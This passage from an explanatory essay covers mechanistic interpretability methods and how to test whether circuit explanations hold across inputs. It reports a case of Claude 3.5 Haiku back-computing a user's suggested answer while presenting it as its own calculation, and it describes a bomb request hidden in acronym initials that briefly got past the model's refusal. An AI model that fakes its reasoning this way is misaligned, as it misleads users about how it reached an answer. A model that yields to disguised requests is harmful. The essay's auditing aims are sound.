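| Third output | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah therefore added a penalty to the transcoder's training for differences between its Jacobian and the layer's:

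‖J(layer) − J(transcoder)‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries, which is 6 for the grids above. Computing whole Jacobians for a large model would take a huge amount of compute, but averaging ‖J(layer)v − J(transcoder)v‖² over random directions v takes little and estimates the penalty up to a constant factor. In the toy example, the penalty removed the memorising feature, though some ordinary features remained slightly distorted.

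Olah presents these results as preliminary and points out two problems. First, a transcoder could artificially improve its match to the layer's Jacobian by learning barely active features with large weights, which would change its own Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. Second, a perfect match may not be desirable in a real model with superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the layer's Jacobian will include small effects of those other things, which the transcoder need not copy.

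The penalty also compares sensitivities only at the training inputs. This is sometimes enough to reveal a rare mechanism. In the two-route network, when a = 1 and b = c = 0, a small increase in c lowers the output by the same amount, whereas "the output is a" implies that c has no effect. But if the network used ReLU(2c − 1) wherever it now uses c, it would give the same outputs on all eight inputs, and small changes to c around 0 would have no effect. The Jacobian at that input would then match "the output is a", and the penalty would not reveal the second route.

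### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Interchange interventions are a stricter test than comparing outputs, but their results depend on how researchers match an algorithm's variables to the network. The usual method matches a variable to a direction in the activations, but an alignment map can be any reversible function that converts activations into new coordinates. Researchers swap some of these coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network.

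*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. The proof depends mainly on the assumptions that different inputs produce different activations in every layer and that, for any given output, every layer has some activations that would produce it. It also assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set, that the network performs the task correctly and that its layers can accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.

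If activations differ for every input, they also identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the two inputs involved in a swap, looks up the algorithm's answer for that swap and supplies activations that make the network give that answer. Interchange accuracy is then 100%, even though the map, rather than the network, computes the answer.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so they also tried to train one. They used the indirect-object task, where the algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. A flexible non-linear map fitted the algorithm to language models from the Pythia family almost perfectly, even when the models had random weights. It also fitted two small models that never learn the task. Linear maps were a much better test, because they came close to a perfect fit only on the fully trained model, and their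 accuracy roughly followed the model's ability at the task.

Restricting the map to linear functions is therefore one way to make the claim informative again, but it assumes that the network stores the relevant variables as directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although such representations do occur in small recurrent networks. Linear maps are a sensible default, but a poor linear fit doesn't prove that the variable is absent.

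Another restriction is that the map must work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low, as a lookup table's would be. Holding out random sentences is not enough, because they contain names the map was trained on.

#### Linear maps that mislead

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can go wrong too. Suppose one direction in a language model distinguishes men from women, and an unrelated direction makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear map can link the two, so that swapping activations between "the man" and "the woman" changes "is" to "are", as if the model chose the verb by the person's gender. They trained maps that did this in a real model, even though the model follows the normal rules of English grammar.

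The next case is more worrying because researchers might believe it. The best methods in the last section located the carried 1 in Llama-3.1's addition only about 66% of the time. Sutter and colleagues controlled the carry much more reliably by using a slightly more flexible linear map.

They then removed the two dimensions that the map used. Llama's addition accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although it should have fallen much further if Llama needed those dimensions to carry. Removing two random dimensions had no effect on average. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so the small drop does not prove that Llama can carry without these dimensions. However, the researchers could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying. This suggests that the map created the link between the carry and the answer.

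The geometry also differed. In the false cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output, but the two directions lined up for a real feature that encodes whether a subject is singular or plural. Anyone who reports a high interchange score can make the same comparison.

### Designing tests that separate rivals

The most useful remedy is to name a rival explanation before running the experiment and find a case where the two predict different results. For example, if Llama carries a 1, removing the two directions that the map connects should damage addition, but if those directions are unrelated, removing them should not. Choosing the rival in advance matters because an unexpected result is easy to reinterpret afterwards as a detail of the favoured explanation.

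*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of non-identifiability. Sometimes the method allows too many explanations, as with unrestricted maps, and the remedy is to allow fewer. In other cases, the network has several pathways that could each produce the answer, and researchers need more varied interventions. Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, so dropping awkward tests can let rejected explanations back in.

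#### Null controls

A null control applies the same method to a system that lacks the proposed mechanism, as with the feature labels for random networks. One can randomise all the weights or only one block, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained version of the network. Each control tests a different alternative explanation. For example, randomising one block helps show whether the result depends on what that block learned.

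With B random networks, a standard formula gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If the real network beats all of 20 random ones, p = 1/21, or about 0.048.

*The Dead Salmons* tried this with probes that predict from BERT's activations whether a film review is positive. In every layer, the probes did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers beat the probes on the random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it comes from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

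Passing a null control rules out only the alternative explanation that the control represents. The explanation "the network uses a" would score much higher than the same explanation of a random network, but it would still be wrong about the inputs with c = 1.

#### Explanations as estimates

The paper's broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Before estimating anything, researchers should state which questions the explanation is supposed to answer, which explanations they will consider and how they will measure error. An explanation's score is its average error over those questions:

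L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, explanation e's answer to q)

If only one explanation has the lowest possible L, it is identifiable for that purpose. If several do, researchers should report all of them. In the example with A and B, someone who tested only outputs should say that either pathway is enough and that the evidence does not distinguish them.

Researchers should also report how much the result changes with different data, random seeds and choices of method. This variation measures ordinary uncertainty, which more data can reduce. It doesn't show whether the explanation is identifiable, because the same wrong explanation might be selected every time.

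Some researchers will object that a network implements one particular algorithm, whatever the statistics show. *The Dead Salmons* accepts that this may be true, but replies that finding that algorithm still requires evidence that singles it out. Simplicity can help, though it could not choose between A and B. The reply seems right, and the proposal asks for little more than a careful experimenter would report anyway. Its weak point is the list of candidates. If the true explanation isn't on the list, a narrow range of uncertainty can be misleading, although a high remaining error may be a sign that it is missing.

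### Deciding whether rivals are equivalent

Two explanations that look different may describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words in some prompts and rarer ones in others. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare words were larger, as if the models copied rare and common words differently.

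Further tests pointed to a single mechanism. The connections found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. A core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model. Activations from prompts with common words and prompts with rare words were interchangeable. The search produced different circuits even when it was repeated on words of similar frequency. When several connections can do the same job, tiny differences in the data can change which ones the search keeps.

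A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected a difference that existed. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. In six of these models, they confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and their method correctly found separate mechanisms.

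A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. Some tests keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. This raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points in the study and made it impossible to tell which connections the accuracy depended on. The stricter test keeps only the connections in the circuit. Even that test cannot detect differences between features within a component, and the study did not examine those differences.

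Other tasks give the opposite result. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task, such as indirect-object sentences with two people and with three. A circuit from one variant often failed on another. The same transfer test can therefore support either conclusion:

| Result of swapping the circuits | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
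| Each works on the other's inputs | One mechanism, or two that these inputs cannot separate |
| Only one works on the other's inputs | One mechanism includes the other, or two mechanisms partly overlap |
| Neither works on the other's inputs | Different mechanisms |

If two explanations make the same predictions for every input and intervention that matters, using either may be harmless. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists do something similar with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but predict the same results. But an equivalence, like an explanation, applies only to a particular set of inputs and interventions. In the two-route network, a circuit with only the a-neuron and a circuit with both neurons are interchangeable on every input with c = 0, but not when c = 1.

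## Finding inputs on which the model uses a different mechanism

A language model can switch mechanisms between prompts that look alike. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku two maths problems to reason through in writing. One needed the square root of 0.64, and the model's features indicated that it did work out the square root of 64. The other needed five times the cosine of 23,423. The model cannot calculate that cosine, but the user had mentioned getting 4 as the final answer, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine.

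The researchers checked this by changing the user's suggested answer. The model's reasoning always led to the new suggestion on the cosine problem, but it still got 8 as the square root of 64. Someone who tested the claim "the model calculates its intermediate steps" only on problems the model could solve would have found it true every time.

In another pair of prompts, a user asked how to make a bomb, first directly and then with the word "bomb" hidden in the initials of other words. The direct request activated features for bomb-making, which activated features for harmful requests, and the model refused. With the disguised request, the model spelled out the word piece by piece without first representing it as a whole, and it began to comply before refusing a sentence later. The model could refuse immediately when the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature on that word by hand, so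 the refusal mechanism still worked but the disguised request had not triggered it.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their maths prompts with a clear guess about what they would find. An auditor usually has no such guess and has to search for inputs on which the model uses a different mechanism.

### Arithmetic as a collection of partial rules

A model's mechanism can vary a lot within one task, such as simple arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance. The MLP layers in the second half of the model produced the answer, and 200 neurons (about 1.5%) in each of those layers were enough for any one operation.

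The researchers then plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt. Many neurons followed a simple rule. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Another rule might depend only on whether the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer 158, but several rules together raise its logit above the others. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one rule, although it counted a neuron as a match even when the overlap was only a little above 60%.

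To test the rules, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy on the problems the rule covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and usually fell less on other problems. They also chose neurons for individual problems, using only the rules that applied to each. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

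The neurons that contribute to the answer change from problem to problem, so an explanation of 226 − 68 may not apply to 412 − 97, even if one calls adding up their contributions a single mechanism. Neurons also don't respond to every input that fits their rules. For example, a neuron for even first numbers might respond to most of them but not to 226. Surprisingly, the problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more associated neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer. The researchers found the circuit using only problems the model answered correctly, so it mainly explains the model's successes.

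When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the arrangement is different because two paths run on the same problem, one for the rough total and another for the last digit. Goodfire describes an "addition module" that also works in parallel. For 6 + 8, it separately finds the remainders of the sum after division by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers, which together identify 14. Parallel paths are easier to discover than partial rules because each path is active on ordinary inputs, where researchers can interfere with it, while a partial rule might apply to only one problem in a thousand and have no effect on the rest.

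### The clock and the pizza

Different networks can also solve the same task in different ways. In modular addition, a network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, just as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks arranged the numbers around circles, with the number u at the angle wu, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number. They then appeared to combine two numbers, u and v, in one of two ways.

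The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles. Its logit for a candidate answer r is

cos(w(u + v − r))

which is highest when r is the correct sum. The "pizza" algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle contains it. Its logit is

|cos(w(u − v)/2)| · cos(w(u + v − r))

The extra factor depends on how far apart u and v are. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so the halfway point between them is the centre of the circle and the factor is 0. The same is true of 2 and 8, so the algorithm cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, even though the sums are different.

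Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The pizza algorithm is weak on numbers that are nearly opposite on a circle. The network made up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one can be close together on another. It was right on 32.8% of sums with one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with six. An explanation based on one circle would therefore work for some pairs of numbers and fail for others in the same network.

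Later researchers disputed that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the original networks and examined all the neurons for one circle together. The clock algorithm should place the sums on a ring, while the pizza algorithm should spread them over a disc. They found a disc in both networks and concluded that the clock does not arise naturally in networks like these. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks, "despite their low level differences", as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders.

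The original networks still differed in their outputs. On a scale where 0 means the correct logit depends entirely on the distance between the two numbers, the supposed pizza network scored 0.17 and the supposed clock network 0.85. The later work makes this look more like a difference of degree than two distinct algorithms. Either way, pairs that are nearly opposite on a circle are the natural place to look for failures.

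### The same components on altered prompts

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 Small performs the indirect-object task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that is repeated and outputting the one that remains. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this account in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using prompts that repeat both names. For example, they inserted "Mary was happy" into the sentence about Mary, John and the drink, just before John gives the drink. Discarding every repeated name would leave nothing to output, but the model still favoured "Mary" over "John" with a probability of about 89%. In another version, "Mary" appeared three times.

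| Times the right name appears | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model on the new prompts because the researchers had mean-ablated every path outside the circuit, including the paths from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. Those heads could therefore detect only the repeated "John", so the circuit correctly ruled out "John", but only because the ablation had hidden the repetition of "Mary". In the full model, several of these heads attended roughly equally to both repeated names. A researcher who had scored the circuit only on correct answers would have thought that it generalised almost perfectly.

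Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. They found the same 26 heads and 110 connections, plus 10 or 20 more connections. These circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference. The model used the original components on the new prompts without following the simple algorithm. The researchers found one head that mostly attended to whichever name came first, which may affect which name the model suppresses, but they did not work out the full mechanism.

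In Makou and colleagues' copying task, by contrast, different connections apparently carried out the same computation. Connections that appeared only in circuits for words of one frequency improved accuracy on words of other frequencies 81–97% as much as on words of that frequency. For the small transformers that used different components for their two rules, the figure was about −6%, meaning no benefit. Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on 75 circuits for subject–verb agreement, and again most differences in structure had little effect on performance.

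Comparing lists of components can therefore mislead in both directions. The transfer test is better evidence, but it measures average accuracy. With 225 test sequences per condition, Makou and colleagues could reliably detect that a circuit did better on its own words only if the difference was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. A mechanism used on one sequence in a thousand would not have affected the result.

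Other tests have found that language models can use different mechanisms within a single task. Makou and colleagues cite 2026 work by Franco and others that sorted the circuits for individual indirect-object prompts into families that followed the sentence template. They also cite Mahaut and Franzon, who reported in 2025 that models can produce similar-looking repetition through quite different computations.

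### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation is usually simpler than the network, and an early set of experiments tested what the simplification leaves out. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, using data with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified part of the attention mechanism and compared the simplified models with the originals on familiar bracket patterns, new patterns and deeper nesting.

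One method compressed the information that determines attention into a few dimensions. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on nearly all familiar patterns. It differed much more often on new patterns, even though the original handled those almost perfectly. The simplified model kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost details that the network needed on new patterns.

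Another method made the network attend only to the bracket with the highest score. This version matched the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time. Studying this version would have led someone to miss some of the original's failures, and studying the compressed model would have led them to underestimate what the original could do.

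The researchers also trained models to predict the next character in Java code. When they compressed individual attention heads, the predictions changed more on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for a head that helped to repeat earlier words. Compressing it reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on those words in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Agreement did not noticeably fall on Java code with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar inputs do not always expose a difference.

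Compression of this kind keeps the directions that vary most across a sample, so it can drop a feature that matters only on rare inputs, because that feature hardly varies. In the two-route network, the a-neuron has a variance of 0.25, while the b-neuron is active on only one input in 20,000 and has a variance of about 0.00005. A researcher could delete the b-neuron and report that the remaining dimension captures 99.98% of the variance, even though that dimension contains no information about b, which determines the output whenever c = 1.

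### Searching for exceptions

#### Splitting the inputs and varying the wording

The easiest search is to divide the test inputs into types and report the result for the worst type as well as the average. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) points out that indirect-object prompts vary in their names, places, objects and sentence templates. GPT-2 Small completed 79.7% of the prompts in that study correctly, so it may also be useful to separate the prompts it got right from those it got wrong. Prompts can also be split by name order. Nainani and colleagues found that when both names were repeated, the model did better if the right name came first, and the overall score was roughly an average of the two cases.

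Splitting the inputs helps only if it separates those on which the model uses a different mechanism. For the claim "the output is a", grouping the two-route network's inputs by the value of c gives a perfect match in one group and a 50% match in the other. Grouping them by a or by b gives a 99.995% match in every group, the same as the overall average. Researchers should therefore choose splits based on how the explanation might fail. If the explanation is that a model discards repeated names, one group should contain sentences where both names are repeated.

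When a researcher tests many groups of inputs, one group may have a high failure rate just by chance. Suppose an explanation fails on 1% of inputs in each of 100 groups, and the researcher tests 100 inputs per group. There is about an 84% chance that at least one group will have four or more failures. The researcher should test that group again on new inputs before concluding that the model uses a different mechanism on it.

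Varying the wording is similar but starts from a single input. A researcher rewrites a prompt so that the right answer stays the same, then checks whether the same features still produce it. Some of the rewrites should break an assumption in the explanation. Nainani and colleagues, for example, added three words, "Mary was happy", to a familiar sentence. Replacing one common name with another would not have revealed the problem that this addition did, because it leaves the structure of the sentence unchanged.

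#### Looking for the largest disagreement

A more direct method is to search for the inputs on which the explanation and the model disagree most. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for three published circuits: the indirect-object circuit, one that completes the description of a Python function by naming its next parameter, and one that completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1794 to 17" with a later year. It tested each circuit on the million combinations of 1,000 inputs and 1,000 sources of replacement activations.

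They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 when the circuit and the model give every word the same probability, and it grows when the circuit gives a low probability to words to which the model gives a high probability.

| Circuit | Average divergence | 99.9th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Python parameter | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
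| Later year | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

The worst cases for the indirect-object circuit often involved giving someone a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences but become active when the object is romantic. They did not identify those parts, so this is only a hypothesis. The dataset had eight possible objects, and the circuit might do worse on others.

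In seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit, the replacement activations came from the same function, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the function it was completing had no such parameter. Components outside the circuit were evidently supplying parameter names. The year circuit did much better, with its top prediction matching the model's in all ten of its worst cases. Most of those cases involved late years such as 94, which leave few possible two-digit answers.

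These tests were stricter than the ones the circuits had originally passed. In the earlier indirect-object data, the replacement activations came from sentences with different names but the same object and place. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let the names, object and place all differ, which partly explains why even the average divergences are high. The divergences alone do not refute the original, narrower claims. The romantic sentences are still a useful discovery, because they are ordinary examples of the task and an average would have hidden them.

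A search like this does not weight inputs by how common they are. In the two-route network, trying all eight combinations of a, b and c reveals two on which the output differs from a. Comparing internal states reveals a third, where a, b and c are all 1 and the output is right but the a-neuron is 0. On the last input with c = 1, where a and b are both 0, the problem shows up only when the researcher changes a and the output stays the same. The search should therefore compare internal states and the effects of interventions as well as outputs.

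Real models have too many possible inputs to try them all, so a search can miss the one on which the explanation fails most badly. Any exception it finds shows that the explanation is false for its stated scope, but if it finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. Researchers can test the search by planting a known exception in a copy of the model and seeing whether the same search finds it.

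#### Checking components that are almost always silent

Another approach starts from the network instead of the inputs. The researcher records how often each component is active during testing and lists those that are almost always inactive but have connections that could affect the output. The b-neuron would be on this list. The researcher then finds real inputs that activate each listed component, by searching a large collection of text or asking a language model to write some, and tests the explanation again on those inputs.

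In a large model, this list could include many neurons, so researchers have to decide which to check first. They could activate each one artificially and start with those that most affect the behaviour in question. A large effect is a reason to look for real inputs that activate the neuron, but it does not show that any exist, since an intervention can activate a dormant pathway.

The method also assumes that the different mechanism has its own components. It would have detected nothing unusual on the sentences with two repeated names, because GPT-2 Small reused all 26 heads. A neuron with a common and a rare meaning, like the Colorado neuron that also responds to tornadoes, would not look silent either. To find such cases, researchers should also look for familiar components that receive information from unusual sources.

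### How much a clean sample establishes

Sometimes every search comes back empty and every random test passes. Suppose that an explanation fails on a proportion p of inputs. The chance that n independent random tests include no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If we set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p, we get

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If there is one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

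For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%, which allows up to 30,000 failures in a hundred million uses. Reducing the bound to one failure in a hundred million would take 300 million clean tests, so researchers need other methods to estimate failures that rare.

In the two-route network, c = 1 on one input in 10,000. The chance that 10,000 random inputs miss it altogether is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

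or about 37%. The chance of seeing no wrong output is higher, at about 61%, because a and b agree on half of the inputs with c = 1. A researcher would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including c = 1, and about 60,000 for a 95% chance of seeing an output that differs from a. Someone who suspected that c mattered could do much better by choosing five random inputs with c = 1, which would reveal a wrong output about 97% of the time.

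The same reasoning applies to measures of disagreement that have no clear line between passing and failing. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many random tests are needed to bound a given percentile of the divergence. With 59 tests, for example, there is a 95% chance that the largest divergence in the sample is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. This matches the 3/n rule, since 3/59 is about 5%. The bound doesn't limit how large the divergence could be on the remaining 5% of inputs.

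#### Tests that are not independent

Only independent tests count in the formula, and there are often fewer of them than there seem to be. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had a million results, but these came from only 1,000 inputs and 1,000 replacements. They therefore suggested treating the results as 1,000 independent tests, which is a conservative choice.

Templates cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. If an explanation's success depended only on the template, passing on all 100,000 sentences would amount to passing 15 tests. Even if someone had picked the templates at random from all those of interest, the bound would be about 18%, compared with the 0.003% that 100,000 independent tests would give.

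Splitting the inputs also weakens the bound for each group. If a researcher divides 10,000 clean tests equally among 100 groups, each group has 100 tests and a bound of about 3%. For 95% confidence that all 100 bounds hold together, each bound has to rise to about 7.3%. Deliberately chosen inputs do not count towards n, because the formula assumes random ones. Researchers should report the two kinds of test separately.

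#### Inputs from a different source

The bound applies only to the source that supplied the test inputs. Suppose that no input is more than k times as common in a new source as in the old one. The failure rate can then be at most k times as high, so the bound becomes

3k/n

If an unusual kind of input becomes ten times as common, 10,000 clean tests still give a bound of 0.3%. But if the two-route network is used where c = 1 half the time, those inputs become 5,000 times as common and the bound rises to 150%, which is uninformative. If the new source contains inputs that the old one never produced, no value of k is large enough.

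This can happen without any change to the network, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a chatbot becomes popular in another country. Jailbreaks are harder still, because people keep rewriting them until one works. The only prompt an attacker sends can be one that made up one in a billion of the test inputs, or that never appeared in them.

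## Reading the mechanism from the weights instead of from examples

After training, a network applies the same weights to every input, so anything the weights imply about its behaviour holds for all inputs, including a jailbreak nobody has written yet. Researchers could in principle discover a second mechanism by reading the weights, without first finding an input that triggers it.

### The weights of the two-route network

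The two-route network, y = ReLU(a − c) + ReLU(b + c − 1), is small enough to read completely. These are all its weights:

| Neuron | From a | From b | From c | Constant | To the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a-neuron | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| b-neuron | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher has only seen inputs with c = 0, so the b-neuron has always been off. The table still contains a path from b to the output, because the b-neuron has a weight of 1 from b and a weight of 1 to the output. The constant of −1 keeps the neuron off unless both b and c are 1. In the other row, c = 1 cancels a. So the network ignores a and outputs b when c = 1, and the researcher can work this out without running the network on any such input.

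Zero weights are even more informative. If the b-neuron's weight from b were 0, we would know without testing that b never affects the output. A nonzero weight shows only that a path exists. For example, if the b-neuron's constant were −2 instead of −1, the path from b would remain, but the neuron would never be active because b + c is at most 2.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku are less general than this because each describes a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one:

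1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads from the model's running state at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones.
2. Run the original model on one prompt. At each layer, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. Keep the attention patterns from this run fixed.
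3. For each pair of active features, multiply the first feature's activation by the weight of its connection to the second. The results are the graph's edges, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input.
4. Remove the features and edges that matter least to the output. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

The error terms make the graph's output match the model's exactly, but only on that prompt. Without them, the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model on only 50% of test prompts. Even a transcoder that matches the model's output perfectly may compute it differently, as the one that memorised a repeated input did.

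One reason Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying on only about a quarter of their prompts is that the graphs treat attention patterns as given. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

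Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, so a mechanism found on one prompt may involve different features on another. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when the model gives an answer because something has switched a feature off.

Unusual prompts are the hardest to explain with transcoder features. When Ameisen and colleagues tried a malware request disguised with scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, which nobody can interpret. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text, so its features explained little of the kind of input an auditor would most want to understand.

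### Virtual weights and interference

Part of each edge in an attribution graph is the same on every prompt. A feature writes a fixed list of numbers to the running state, and a later feature reads the state with another fixed list. The virtual weight between them is the product of the two lists:

V = w · r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here w is what the first feature writes and r is what the second reads. If w = (1, 2) and r = (3, −1), then V = 3 − 2 = 1. Whenever the first feature is active, it excites the second if V is positive and inhibits it if V is negative. If the first feature writes at several layers, w is the sum of the lists it writes at layers before the second feature.

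Ameisen and colleagues found virtual weights quite readable when they restricted them to features active on two-digit sums. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both connected to features for numbers ending in 5. Most virtual weights were much harder to understand across all kinds of text. Many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming a game were to features unrelated to games.

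Superposition makes such connections unavoidable. The toy network that stored five features in two dimensions, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, only had to reproduce its input, so each feature should connect only to itself. But the features' directions overlap. If each direction has length 1, a feature has a virtual weight of 1 to itself, about 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 to each of the other two. Only five of the 25 virtual weights are useful. The other 20 are interference weights, which are connections that arise because the network has fewer dimensions than features and that are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour.

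In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write that they studied single prompts mainly to avoid interference. Two features that never occur together can have a large virtual weight between them, but this connection will not appear in any attribution graph. They think alignment researchers can probably mostly ignore interference weights, though they aren't fully convinced. They also suggest that global analysis may be possible only if this is true. Ignoring these weights is risky when a claim covers every input, because the connections are still in the network. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

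One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V · average(source × target) / average(target)

This made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret. However, the averages come from a sample of text, so the adjusted weights now depend on the data. The formula also handles inhibition badly. In the two-route network, a stops mattering when c = 1 because the connection from c to the a-neuron has a weight of −1. But the a-neuron is always 0 when c = 1, so the two are never active together and the connection's adjusted weight is 0, however many inputs with c = 1 the sample contains.

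### Scoring every weight in a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic measured interference in a real language model, a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters that they trained on English text and code. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and calculated the virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. There were about 331 million of these weights, more than 100 times the number of original parameters.

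For example, the model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse.

Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. **Effectiveness** measures how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, averaged over the training text:

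effectiveness = ½ · average of Varₚ(s)

Here s lists the amounts the weight adds to each token's logit, and Varₚ is the variance of those amounts when each token counts in proportion to its probability p. Suppose a weight adds 2 to one token's logit and nothing to the others. If that token's probability is 30%, the score on that input is 0.42, but if it is 0.01%, the score is only 0.0002. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other parts of the model make the token it promotes very unlikely.

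**Helpfulness** is the average rise in the model's loss when researchers remove the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight. It measures more directly whether a weight is useful, but it takes far more computation for weights that don't lead directly to the output.

The connection to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best ones from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness instead of size put "T" first and "E" second, which both make sense. Size was a better guide for a feature that responds to Chinese text, whose largest weights pointed to Chinese characters. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, while those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

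The researchers then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss, which had been about 3.3 at the end of training:

| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
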